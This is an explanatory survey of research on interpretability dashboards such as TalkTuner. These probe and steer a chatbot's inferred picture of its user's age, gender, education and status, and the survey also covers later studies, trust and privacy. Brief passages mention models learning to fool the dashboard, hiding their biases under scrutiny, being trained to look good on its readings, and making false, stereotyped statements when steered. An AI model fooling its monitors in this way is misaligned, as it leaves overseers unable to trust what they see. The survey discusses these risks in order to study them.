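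That works for errors people can see, but not for a gauge that is consistently wrong, like the truth probes that misread negated statements. At a 2025 workshop on the lab's prototype at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, some participants objected that certain probes reflect stereotypes more than insight. In *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, the slides for a public talk, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) describe one way to check a probe. They compared a wealth probe's readings for someone who says "I have a Rolls-Royce car" with its readings for someone who says a friend's friend has one, and they present the result as evidence that the probe responds to more than the words.

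### Too much trust

A dashboard is supposed to help people trust a chatbot by the right amount, which sometimes means trusting it less. If the MIT result holds up, that display worked against this goal, because people trusted the chatbot more without any sign that they understood it better. In the lab's own study of TalkTuner, by contrast, Viégas and Wattenberg report that users became "wiser and more distrustful". This may be because the MIT chart mostly showed people that their companion would be pleasant, while TalkTuner showed them what the chatbot had inferred about them. Neither study shows whether people would notice when the display itself was wrong.

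### What is easy to measure

The workshop's participants also worried that simple interfaces can hide more than they explain. Viégas and Wattenberg reply that a few important dimensions may be enough to provide useful transparency, and that only long experience will show which ones to choose. That choice could be hard. In the MIT figures, hallucination, one of the traits a user most needs to know about, had the least reliable score, while formality had one of the more reliable ones. A designer who kept only the reliable gauges would leave out some of the most important.

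A dashboard might also help people who want a chatbot to misbehave, by showing them when they were getting closer. Viégas and Wattenberg compare this to a speedometer, which tempts some drivers to find out how fast the car will go but is still worth having. They take more seriously the risk that a harmful system could learn to fool the dashboard or trick people into revealing its readings, and they suggest a social norm against telling a robot its own emotions. Such a norm would restrain users, but developers could still train a model on its readings, rewarding it for states that look good on the dashboard.

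## Reading and changing a chatbot's model of its user

When Viégas and Wattenberg proposed the dashboard in 2023, they had no specific evidence that any large chatbot had a user model. A year later, Chen and colleagues looked for one in LLaMa2Chat-13B, Meta's open chat model with 13 billion weights, and built the TalkTuner dashboard on what they found. There was some reason to expect a user model, since text depends on who wrote it. A network trained to predict text should therefore benefit from estimating the writer's attributes, much as a network trained on human chess games benefits from estimating the players' skill. The team trained probes to read four attributes of the user from the model's activations, then steered the model along the probes' directions to see whether its answers changed.

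### Invented users

Training a probe takes labelled examples, and the team found no suitable collection of real chatbot conversations that recorded who the users were. They therefore had two language models, GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat itself, invent some. A typical prompt asked for a conversation between a human user and an AI assistant, stated that the user was male, for instance, and told the model to make sure the conversation reflected this. The researchers collected 13,900 conversations in this way, averaging 7.5 turns. They chose attributes that influence decisions such as hiring, college admissions and loans:

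| Attribute | Categories | Conversations | GPT-4 agreed with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Child (under 13), adolescent (13–17), adult (18–64), older adult (over 64) | 4,000 | 88% |
| Gender | Male, female | 2,400 | 93% |
| Education | Some schooling, high school, college or more | 4,500 | Not reported |
| Socioeconomic status | Lower, middle, upper | 3,000 | 95% |

The team had GPT-4 guess each invented user's attribute and compared its guess with the label, rather than reading every conversation by hand. Most disagreements about age were between neighbouring groups, mainly children and adolescents. GPT-4 could not determine a user's education unless the conversation stated it, and it confused middle school with high school, so the team reported no figure for education.

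GPT-4 also counted the topics, from 101 for gender to 171 for age, and looked for attributes that the prompts had not asked for. If most of the invented users who bought luxury cars were men, for example, a probe for wealth might learn to detect men instead. GPT-4 found such correlations at a rate of 1.3% or less for every attribute.

Chen and colleagues removed non-binary users from the data because the conversations and the resulting probes were poor and confused gender identity with sexual orientation. The system has separate probes for male and female, so a user can score low or high on both, but it has no category for non-binary people.

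### Reading probes and control probes

The researchers trained a linear probe for each category at each layer to distinguish that category from the others. They used four-fifths of the conversations for training and the rest for testing. Each probe's input was the residual stream for a single token, a list of 5,120 numbers, and they tried two choices of token.

For the *reading* probes, the researchers followed the user's last message with an unfinished sentence in the chatbot's voice, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and took the activation at its final word. The model has to predict a word for the user's gender to continue that sentence, so the activation should contain whatever the model can infer about it. For the *control* probes, they took the activation at the end of the user's last message, where the chatbot starts its reply.

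The reading probes were slightly more accurate on the held-out conversations. For comparison, the researchers also asked the chatbot directly for the attribute. They tried putting the question in the user's message, in a system message and in the opening of the chatbot's own reply, and the table gives the best of the three results for each attribute:

| Accuracy | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
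|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading probe | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Control probe | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Asking the chatbot | 60% | 86% | 60% | 77% |

Asking the chatbot did worse than probing it, partly because Meta had trained the model not to guess. When the user asked the question about gender, the chatbot declined to answer in 88% of conversations. In one such case, the researchers applied the model's final step to the output of its intermediate layers. These layers predicted the right gender, but the last two layers overrode the prediction. A probe can read the information before that happens.

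The probes needed little data. Accuracy levelled off after about 300 to 500 conversations per category.

### Changing the user model

The team steered the chatbot by adding a probe's weights, multiplied by 8, to the residual stream at layers 20 to 29 for every token of the reply. They chose these settings using a few questions that they left out of the test. Inference-time intervention, by comparison, shifts only 48 attention heads.

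For each attribute, the test used 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event (gender) or which laptop to buy (socioeconomic status). The chatbot answered each question twice, steered once toward each of two contrasting groups: older adults and adolescents, women and men, people with a college education and people with only some schooling, or people of high and low status. GPT-4 then saw both answers in random order and chose the one more targeted to a named group. Random guessing would be right half the time.

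| Steering success | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control probe | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |
| Reading probe | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |

With 30 questions per attribute, the control probes succeeded on 117 of 120 questions and the reading probes on 105.

Some of the changes in the chatbot's answers were ones a designer might want. When the researchers steered its model of the user toward someone with little schooling, the chatbot compared DNA to a book of instructions for building living things. When they steered the model toward an older adult, the chatbot recommended foods that help prevent diabetes and heart disease. As they strengthened the shift toward high status, it recommended more expensive cars and New York apartments.

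More troublingly, steering led the chatbot to make a false statement about flights. Asked for the best way to travel from Los Angeles to Hawaii, the unsteered chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the team steered it toward a user of low socioeconomic status, it said no direct flights were available. A traveller on a tight budget might prefer a cheaper connecting flight, but would not benefit from being misinformed about direct ones. GPT-4 judged only how well an answer suited a group, so the test could not distinguish helpful tailoring from a false statement like this.

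Chen and colleagues did not compare steering with telling the chatbot the user's age or income. They argue that steering keeps personal details out of the stored conversation, and that a chatbot may lose track of details the user doesn't repeat. These are reasonable advantages for a dashboard, but they don't show that steering controls the answers better. In other researchers' tests, prompting has usually given more control.

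### Why the better reader steered worse

For all four attributes, the reading probes were more accurate but steered less well. The team made both kinds of shift the same length, so the difference in steering comes from their direction.

The control directions probably steer better partly because of where their probes were trained. A reading probe is trained at the end of a sentence about the user, where the model's task is to name an attribute. A control probe is trained at the point just before a reply, when the model may be about to plan a trip or explain a poem. Chen and colleagues suggest that this variety of tasks helped. The control probe was also trained at the position in the conversation where steering begins.

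They also plotted layer 26's activations for the conversations about age. Moving younger users' activations along the reading probe's direction took them outside the region where the model's activations normally lie, while moving them a suitable distance along the control probe's direction put them among older users' activations. The weights of the truth probes in inference-time intervention had a similar weakness to the reading probe's.

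When a user asked for car recommendations and the researchers used the reading probe to steer the chatbot's model of the user toward high status, the chatbot recommended luxury brands but kept its ordinary greeting. When they used the control probe instead, it also changed its tone and began, "Good day to you, sir/madam!"

### The user or the user's words

In slides for an October colloquium, Viégas (2024) asks whether such probes have found "a world model or a word model". The user's message might affect the answer through an internal model of the user, or only through word associations. High probe accuracy doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because the invented users were written to reveal their attributes.

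Garg tested how much the wording alone reveals about users by training classifiers on the released conversations using only counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters. The classifiers were 98% accurate for age, 92% for gender, 97% for education and 96% for socioeconomic status. The published accuracies of the reading probes are all within the margin of error of these figures, and every control probe scored lower. Using only the user's side of the conversation gave almost the same results, so the clues were in what the invented users wrote.

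When Garg trained the classifiers on the GPT-3.5 conversations and tested them on LLaMa2Chat's, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. Some of the clues the classifiers had learned therefore reflected how GPT-3.5 portrays a woman or a teenager, rather than the attribute itself.

Probes on the last word of the added sentence have to become more accurate in deeper layers, whether they detect an estimate of the user or only a record of the words used. That word is always the same, so its activation starts out nearly identical for every conversation, and accuracy rises as attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. The rise that Chen and colleagues reported therefore doesn't by itself support their suggestion that the probes were not just picking up the raw text.

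On this data, the user model also fails the lab's later test for a *learned* world model, which requires that no function as simple as the probe can compute the model from the input. It fails because Garg's best classifiers were linear, like the probes. As he points out, this does not show that LLaMa2Chat lacks a user model, since wording that reveals an attribute to a word-counting classifier would also reveal it to a language model. Settling the question would take conversations whose wording does not reveal the attribute.

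The researchers' test on real writing comes closer to this. They took 3,044 Reddit users who had labeled their own gender, put five of each user's comments into a message to the chatbot, and applied the probes without retraining them. The reading probe was 85% accurate and the control probe 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. The users weren't writing to show their gender, but their comments may still have contained obvious clues, and Garg's comparison covers only the invented conversations. Accuracy was also lower for the people who later tried the TalkTuner dashboard, averaging 78% after six turns.

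### A prompted guess and a lenient judge

A separate problem is that the sentence added for the reading probes in effect prompts the model to infer the user's gender, which it might not do when it is only planning a trip. Results from the control probes partly address this objection, because those probes worked without the sentence and steering along their directions changed the answers. But TalkTuner displays the output of the reading probes and steers with the control probes, so its gauges may show what the chatbot would infer if prompted, while its replies depend on a somewhat different representation.

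The steering results are better evidence than the accuracies, since word counts cannot explain why an answer changes when the conversation stays the same. But GPT-4 only compared two steered answers, never a steered answer with an unsteered one, so a pair could pass even if only one of the shifts had any effect. A judge looking for an answer targeted to women may also favor stereotyped answers, whether or not the chatbot would ordinarily give them to a woman.

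Chen and colleagues also report no comparison with random directions, which would show how often an arbitrary shift passes the same test. For these reasons, the results support the modest conclusion that LLaMa2Chat has directions that correspond to kinds of people, and that shifting its activations along them makes its answers suit those people. They are weaker evidence that the model represents its actual user along these directions in ordinary use.

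### Stereotypes and stated identity

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, object that the lab's invented users reveal their attributes mostly through stereotypes, because a language model wrote them. A probe trained on such data cannot distinguish a user who is a woman from one who mentions things that people associate with women. To distinguish them, they built 14,000 conversations from templates. Each user begins with an introduction that either states a demographic group ("I am a 16-year-old") or doesn't. Over six more rounds, the user asks for advice about a food, drink, hobby or character trait. The items are either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypical of some group, such as miso soup for Asian users.

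They tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on age, gender, race and socioeconomic status. They trained their probes only on the introductions, with an extra category for "no information", and used the same kind of added sentence as the lab. They also asked the chatbots direct questions, such as "What is my race?", and tested them indirectly with requests whose answers should depend on the user's background.

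When users said which demographic group they belonged to and then discussed neutral topics, Llama's probes still identified the group correctly more than 90% of the time at the end of the conversation. OLMo's accuracy fell to 67% for age. When users didn't state a group, stereotypical topics strongly affected the readings. Gemma's probe classed the user as Asian 98.8% of the time after conversations with stereotypically Asian items, compared with 7.4% after neutral ones. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

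When the user asked directly, with questions such as "What is my race?", the chatbots named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. Indirect requests sometimes revealed the assumption. After such a conversation, Llama wrote a story about the user attending a festival of their own culture, with Korean street food and K-pop.

Stereotypes sometimes outweighed what users had said about themselves. Llama's probe assigned users the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time when their interests clashed with their stated gender. Gemma was the most affected. Its probe favoured the stereotyped group over the stated one for non-binary users, white users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests. Gemma's answers to indirect questions also mentioned the wrong gender more often, by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points.

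The probes were trained only on one-line introductions, and with neutral topics they drifted toward classifying users of Llama and Gemma as children, though nothing in the conversations suggested this. Some of the readings after stereotypical topics may be similar errors, triggered by words like "miso". The changes in what the chatbots wrote are therefore stronger evidence than the probe readings, though these changes were smaller and affected fewer groups. The templates and stereotypes were also largely American.

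Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the errors with the lab's steering method. Steering toward the group that the user had stated worked well. By the end of the conversation, the model assigned that group the highest probability in more than 77% of cases, and for many groups in all of them. Very strong steering, however, made the model simply repeat the group's name. For users who had said nothing about themselves, steering toward "no information" mostly failed, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. Dashboard controls that work by adding a direction may therefore be unable to stop a chatbot from making assumptions about its user.

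### Reading richer descriptions of the user

Fixed categories such as "female" or "upper class" leave out much of what a chatbot might infer. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) describes probes for how warm and competent a message's writer seems, two dimensions that psychologists use to describe first impressions. The researchers again used generated messages, but human annotators largely agreed with the traits specified for them. The best probes were more accurate than asking the models, and more accurate than a classifier based only on word counts. The lab's paper did not include a word-count comparison.

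The research organization Transluce has gone further than the simple probe by training a decoder to extract descriptions of the user from a model's activations. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a chatbot that infers a user is paranoid and then reinforces unfounded fears. They report that the decoder does better than direct questioning, works in contexts it was not trained on, and predicts how the model's behaviour changes after targeted edits to its computation. A powerful decoder can draw conclusions that the model never drew, as critics suspected of the two-layer probes in Othello. The decoder's ability to predict the effects of edits is the best evidence against this, because made-up descriptions would not help much with those predictions.

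### What models infer in ordinary conversations

The lab and Neplenbroek and colleagues both trained their probes on users whose attributes someone had specified. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* that those attributes are the wrong standard, because a user model can be mistaken. They wanted to recover who the model takes the user to be, so they took their labels from the model itself.

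The researchers used about 58,000 conversations. Roughly half came from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots, and the rest were adversarial prompts meant to get around a chatbot's safeguards. After each conversation, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 attributes that included gender, income, trust in AI and emotional state. They varied the order of the options and averaged the probabilities the model gave to each answer. They call these averages the model's beliefs.

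They then trained two matrices, A and B, to carry these beliefs between two copies of the same model. One copy receives the conversation, and A compresses its activation **h** at the last token into a list of only 128 numbers:

**v** = A**h**

The other copy receives a question about the user but not the conversation. B turns **v** back into a list of full length and adds it to that copy's activation **h**′:

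new **h**′ = **h**′ + B**v**

Training adjusts A and B until the second copy answers the questions with the same probabilities as the first. The second copy gets information about the user only through the 128 numbers, so the training favors information that can change the model's answers. An ordinary probe is trained to pick up information that merely correlates with a label.

The team applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They also trained probes on short statements in which the user gives away an attribute, in the style of *Reading Between the Prompts*, and tested them on the natural conversations. The scores are F1, averaged over categories:

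| Probes trained on | Tested on stated clues | Tested on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Stated clues | 0.98–0.99 | 0.39–0.43 |
| Natural conversations | 0.58–0.72 | 0.70–0.72 |

Probes that look almost perfect on artificial data can therefore fail on real conversations. Holmov and colleagues did not test the lab's own probes, which were trained on whole invented conversations and might transfer better than probes trained on a single opening line. The gap may arise because the clue-based probes miss what the model infers from ordinary conversation, or because the multiple-choice questions prompt guesses that play no part in ordinary conversation. The second possibility is also an objection to the lab's added sentence.

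They steered the model along the difference between the average **v** for two groups, such as male and female users. In Llama, this changed answers to the questions about the user as intended 78% of the time, compared with 21% for a shift computed from the full activations and 13% for a random one. The advantage over full activations was 23 percentage points in OLMo and 13 in Qwen, where random shifts succeeded 27% of the time. Some advantage was to be expected because B was trained to change answers to these same questions. The evidence that steering affects ordinary replies is limited to a few examples, in which it changed a story's protagonist or a film recommendation.

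Steering one attribute also disturbed the others. In Llama, answers about the twelve attributes not being steered changed 37% of the time on average. Chen and colleagues had assumed that the model represents attributes independently, and they list this assumption among their limitations. If steering has the same effect in LLaMa2Chat, a person who corrects one dashboard setting could accidentally change several others.

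The 128-number lists were very similar from one user to the next, so the researchers treated their average as each model's default user. In all three models, the default user was male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-intentioned. Only the reading for good intentions had high confidence, and the average depends on the conversations used to compute it. The researchers also found that changing a model's estimate of the user's intentions affected how often it refused harmful requests, so the user model matters for safety as well as personalization.

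These experiments examined one layer in each of three models with seven or eight billion parameters, and tested attributes the researchers had chosen in advance. Holmov and colleagues cite a 2026 Transluce study of much larger systems, in which Zhong and colleagues found that frontier models change their behaviour based on the identity they infer for the user but rarely mention doing so.

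## TalkTuner: the dashboard and what its users made of it

Chen and colleagues built their probes into a working chatbot, TalkTuner, to find out how people react when they can see a chatbot's model of them. It looks like an ordinary chat window, with a panel on the left listing the four attributes the team had trained probes for: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Each attribute starts as "unknown". After each turn, the reading probes run on the model's new activations, and bars in the panel show their confidence in each category, such as "adult" or "older adult".

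Small clues can move the bars. According to Weaver, a greeting like "Hi, how are you?" might shift the age reading from child to adolescent or adult, and mentioning a transistor radio might shift it to older adult. The bars show the probes' confidence, not the chatbot's, so a long bar for "older adult" means only that the activations resemble those from the invented conversations with older adults.

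A user who thinks a reading is wrong, or who is curious, can pin the attribute to another category. TalkTuner then steers the chatbot toward that category and can regenerate its last answer. In an example from Chen's *Demo of our TalkTuner system*, the user sets gender to male, and the new answer recommends more masculine clothes. This is in effect a small intervention, since only the pinned attribute changes. One pair of answers is weak evidence, though, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the second answer might have differed anyway.

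### Three goals and a design probe

The team wanted the dashboard to show people how the chatbot represents them, let them adjust and correct that representation, and improve the chat without distracting from it. These goals compete to some extent. A panel with fifty readings would show more than one with four, but few people would keep checking it during a chat.

Chen and colleagues call TalkTuner a design probe, meaning a prototype that people try so that designers can learn how they respond to an idea. The term is unrelated to the probing classifiers inside TalkTuner. Nobody had yet shown ordinary users a live readout of a chatbot's user model, so the team wanted reactions and suggestions about what it should contain more than proof that the design worked. In the abstract of her December 2024 talk *AI Dashboard Design*, Viégas likewise describes an "initial user study" and argues that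 interpretability must be accessible to lay users as well as experts if it is to make neural networks safer.

### What the 19 participants did

The study's 19 participants, mostly students and researchers, carried out set tasks with three versions of the system: a plain chatbot, one with a read-only dashboard, and one whose dashboard also had controls. Comparing the versions helps separate people's reactions to seeing the user model from their reactions to changing it. The researchers interviewed the participants afterwards.

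After six turns of conversation, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Eight participants said they were surprised that the user model existed and was so accurate.

The figure is less impressive for this group than it sounds. Suppose all 19 were college-educated adults, as one would roughly expect of students and researchers. A panel that always showed "adult" and "college or more" and picked a gender at random would then be right about 83% of the time. Accuracy rose during the conversations, which would not happen with a fixed guess, but the readings began at "unknown" and could hardly have become less accurate. The average also leaves out socioeconomic status, the attribute behind some of the most striking changes in the chatbot's answers.

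Accuracy rose over a conversation for men but only a little for women. Holmov and colleagues later found that the default user in three other chatbots was male, which may explain the difference. If LLaMa2Chat has the same default, it would need much stronger evidence to be right about a woman than about a man. Viégas's conversation in Portuguese fits this pattern, since ChatGPT addressed her as a man until she mentioned a dress.

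### Transparency, control and trust

Seven participants said, without being asked for a rating, that the dashboard made the chatbot more transparent. One explained that it showed how the model's picture of the user "could be feeding into its responses". Nine called the dashboard engaging or interesting, and eleven enjoyed it and wanted to use it again. Chen and colleagues also report that it increased people's sense of control.

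Participants tended to trust the chatbot more when its user model was accurate, but the stereotyped behaviour they found with the dashboard often lowered their trust. They noticed, for example, that the chatbot gave women shorter and less detailed answers than men. Without the controls, a woman who received a short answer could not have seen what answer a man would get.

Trusting a chatbot because its readings of the user are accurate is risky, since it can be right about the user and still give wrong answers. In the case of the false claim about flights to Hawaii, a traveller with little money would have seen a correct reading on the dashboard beside an incorrect answer. The reading is useful as a warning to ask again with another setting, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a sign that the chatbot was competent.

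Wattenberg told Weaver that the same system can give opposite answers depending only on who the user is, and that this can be good tailoring or a problem. The dashboard shows that an answer changed with gender, for instance, but users have to judge for themselves which version was better.

### Discomfort and privacy

Some participants disliked being analyzed at all, and one described "an uncomfortable element" in the thought of an AI working out who they were from behind the screen. To correct the chatbot with the dashboard's controls, a user has to choose a category, and one participant pointed out that a person of low socioeconomic status might not enjoy marking themselves as low.

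Others felt the same unease but drew the opposite conclusion. One said that if the user model was always there, "I'd rather see it and be able to ...". This is the strongest privacy argument for the dashboard, since hiding the readings would not stop the model from making inferences about users.

It doesn't fully resolve the privacy worry, however. Inside the model, an inference about income is a pattern in thousands of unlabeled numbers that nobody can read directly. A probe converts the pattern into a label that a company could store, sell or combine with other data. A company can do this without showing its users anything, so a public dashboard is hardly the main danger, but the dashboard relies on the same kind of probe.

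### What a sample of 19 can support

A small study is a good way to discover users' reactions. If one person in ten would raise a particular worry, the chance that at least one of 19 people raises it is 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or about 86%. The comments about marking oneself as poor and about shorter answers for women are valuable even if only one or two people made them, because they give designers something specific to fix or investigate.

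The study is a poor measure of how common these reactions are. Eleven of the 19 participants (58%) wanted to use the dashboard again, but even with a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The sample was not random, and students and researchers probably know more about AI than most chatbot users and may be more inclined to enjoy an unfamiliar research tool. Almost none of the participants can have been children or elderly, although the chatbot's model of age matters most for those groups. The study also can't show whether people would still look at the panel after a month.

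Some later accounts describe the work inaccurately. Weaver and the Berkman Klein Center's February 2026 notice of Weaver's story both list race among the attributes on the dashboard, but Chen and colleagues did not test race. The error matters because Neplenbroek and colleagues did test race and found that stereotyped topics could strongly affect the readings. Weaver also calls all 19 participants students and writes that the chatbot became more accurate as it talked to more users. Accuracy instead rose within each conversation, as the chatbot received more text from the same person.

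### A larger test, of the chatbot's own state

The MIT Media Lab group that tested a chart of chatbot traits on 80 people in 2025 has since run a randomized experiment with 246 people, reported in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026). Their dashboard shows a system model, not a user model, so the study tests the other half of Viégas and Wattenberg's proposal and does not replicate the TalkTuner study.

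The team found that the 2025 chart made no measurable difference to what people did. That study used Llama-3.2-3B, but the team now writes that models of that size behaved too inconsistently in conversation for reliable analysis, and the new study uses the larger Llama-3.1-8B. The chart now updates at every turn, because a chatbot's character can drift during a conversation. A second panel plots how chosen traits have changed since the start.

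To avoid overwhelming people, the display covers only six traits: empathy, toxicity, romanticness, sycophancy, sophistication and roboticness. The researchers generated 400 responses per trait, discarded those that another model judged too weak, and built the trait's vector from the rest, much as before. They now take the score at the end of the user's latest message and express it as a multiple of the trait's vector, so a score of 1 equals the distance between the average response with the trait and the average response with its opposite. The display can therefore change before the chatbot starts to answer.

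To check the scores, the researchers had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, write 100 system prompts per trait, ten at each level from 1 to 10. Three people, one of them an author, rated a tenth of the prompts, and their ratings differed from the requested level by about one point on average. The requested level explained at least 90% of the variation in the scores for all six traits, compared with 34% to 90% in the 2025 version. However, the researchers again used the same check to choose the layer, and it still compares the scores with what a prompt asks for, not with how the chatbot then behaves.

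In the experiment, participants read a system prompt and predicted how the chatbot would behave, had a timed conversation with it, and then judged the behaviour they had seen. Some saw no chart, some saw a static one and some saw the one that updates. The chatbot played either a helpful assistant or a fictional character.

People with either chart predicted and judged the behaviour better than those without one, by about 0.36 standard deviations. If the results follow a bell curve, the average person with a chart did better than about 64% of those without. People with the updating chart did better than those with the static one by a further 0.32 standard deviations, and found it about as easy to use. The charts also reduced overconfidence, whereas trust rose slightly among people who saw the 2025 chart.

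This is the best evidence so far that a readout of activations can help ordinary users understand a chatbot. The effect is modest, and its value depends on the scores being right, because seeing a score makes it easier to give a judgment that matches it. The result doesn't automatically apply to a user model like TalkTuner's, because people can immediately spot a mistake about their own age or gender but have no independent way to check a sycophancy score.

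### Steering by preference

Other researchers have tested user control without displaying what the model infers. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025) let people steer a chatbot along a preference, such as from budget to luxury. Asked where to eat dinner, the chatbot suggests casual chain restaurants at the budget end and restaurants with Michelin stars at the luxury end. As in TalkTuner, the steering vectors are the weights of linear probes. The team tested the method on five open models with 1.6 to 9 billion parameters.

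They built three interfaces. The first gives the user a slider. The second has the user choose between sample answers before the conversation until the setting settles. The third has no visible control and adjusts the setting based on whether the user's replies sound pleased. This third interface is nearly the reverse of TalkTuner, because the system keeps a running estimate of the user and acts on it without showing it to them.

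Fourteen people tried the interfaces. Bo and colleagues conclude that steering could match people's preferences better than prompting alone when a chatbot has no information about them yet. Participants disagreed about how much control and transparency they wanted, and about how long a setting should last. Again, the sample is large enough to show what reactions exist, but not how common they are.

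The slider suggests a way to avoid the discomfort that the TalkTuner participant described. Someone who wants cheaper restaurants can set that preference without declaring a social class or getting everything else the model associates with that class, such as simpler explanations. But a preference slider can't show users that a chatbot has already classified them as poor, so it would add to the readings rather than replace them.

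Bo and colleagues steered one preference at a time, partly because too much steering makes a model unstable. TalkTuner has controls for four attributes, so a designer would need to test whether the model stays stable when a user sets several at once.

### Zittrain's baby shower

Viégas and Wattenberg presented the dashboard in a March 2025 talk at the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society (Berkman Klein Center, *How Do AI Chatbots See Us?*, 2025). In May, Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who directs the center, brought it to a wider public by writing about it in The Atlantic.

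Slashdot's *People Should Know About the 'Beliefs' LLMs Form About Them While Conversing* reproduces Zittrain's main example. He asked for a gift idea for a baby shower, and the dashboard showed him as a young, middle-class woman. The chatbot suggested diapers and wipes. When he added that the party was on Manhattan's Upper East Side, the reading changed to upper-class and the chatbot suggested luxury brands. He then said that the baby was his boss's and that he would be coming by subway from the factory in Queens where he worked. The reading changed to a working-class man, and the chatbot suggested a practical blanket or a thank-you card.

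Some of this is sensible, since a factory worker probably has less to spend than a guest who lives on the Upper East Side. The change of gender has no such justification, because nothing in the message stated it. (Slashdot's summary credits the readings to a tool from Transluce, but Chen and colleagues trained their own probes.)

Zittrain argues that users "or their proxies" should be able to see how a model's behaviour depends on its stereotypes. The proxies may matter more, because an individual sees one conversation at a time, while an auditor could ask the same thousand questions under different gender settings and measure the difference. The Berkman Klein Center's *What AI Thinks It Knows About You* (2025) also quotes his point that if people can measure these assumptions accurately, they can try to insist that the model "believe" something else. The experiments on steering toward "no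 information" suggest that changing the model's assumptions will be harder when the user wants it to assume nothing.

Zittrain also points out that companies could use such readings commercially. A car dealer's chatbot could accurately estimate how much a buyer is ready to spend from a casual conversation. Advertisers have long tried to collect this kind of information, but people tell a chatbot more than they type into a search box. He notes that no policy governs what happens to that information.

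One Slashdot reader objected that a human could make the same deductions from the same words. That is true, but a customer knows that a salesperson is sizing them up and can see whose interests the salesperson serves. Another reader accepted that such systems need scrutiny but objected to words such as "beliefs" and "judgments", which in his view suggest intentions where there are only statistical correlations. Zittrain had already called "beliefs" anthropomorphic, and little in his argument depends on the word. If changing a direction in the activations changes what a customer is offered, the customer has an interest in knowing, whatever the direction is called.

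### Proposals from the workshop

The Berkman Klein Center also held the 2025 workshop on the prototype at which participants worried about stereotyped probes and oversimplified displays. Weaver reports two further worries, that models might come to conceal their biases under scrutiny and that malicious people could use dashboards as weapons.

Participants proposed testing on real conversations instead of invented ones, giving people access to the traits a system has inferred about them, and creating policy incentives for companies to open their models. Holmov and colleagues have begun on the first of these and found poor transfer from artificial clues to real exchanges. This strengthens the case for doing that work before anyone grants a right to see inferred traits, because a right to see unreliable readings would be of little value.

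Viégas and Wattenberg add that dashboards with controls may be especially important for children and other vulnerable users. A parent might lock the age setting to "child", for instance. The evidence doesn't yet show that this would make answers safe, because the steering tests measured only whether an answer suited an age group. A model can adopt a simpler tone and still include harmful content.

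### Access to inferences

Privacy law mostly concerns records, which a person can ask to see, correct or delete. This fits chatbots badly because there may be no stored record to request. The model recomputes its estimate of the user, which TalkTuner displays, as the conversation goes on.

Ogbogu's *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* (2026) makes a broader version of this argument. Recent US federal proposals would protect inferred data, but he thinks they still treat harm as coming from identifiable pieces of information. He wants the law to also govern the ability to make sensitive inferences, with wider definitions of protected data and enforceable impact assessments. In his example, GPT-4 used a Reddit post about getting stuck on a commute while waiting to make a "hook turn" to correctly place the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. A dashboard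 with four attributes would not have shown this inference, and no fixed list of attributes could cover everything a model might infer.

Existing privacy settings don't show users what the model infers about them. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) describes a simulation of ChatGPT that includes two of its built-in controls. One turns memory on or off, and the other stops the company from using a person's conversations for training. Both affect what happens to the user's words after the conversation.

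Some organizations have built displays closer to the lab's idea. In 2025 Viégas and Wattenberg pointed to the startup Goodfire and the nonprofit Transluce, which were making interfaces that show key features inside a chatbot and let people adjust them. They noted that the interfaces did not explicitly address the user model.

A company with a closed model could build a user-model dashboard itself, since it has the activations. The workshop's call for open models concerns whether outsiders could then test it. Outside researchers could compare the dashboard's readings with what users say about themselves, but without the activations they could not test whether the directions it displays are the ones that shape the model's answers.
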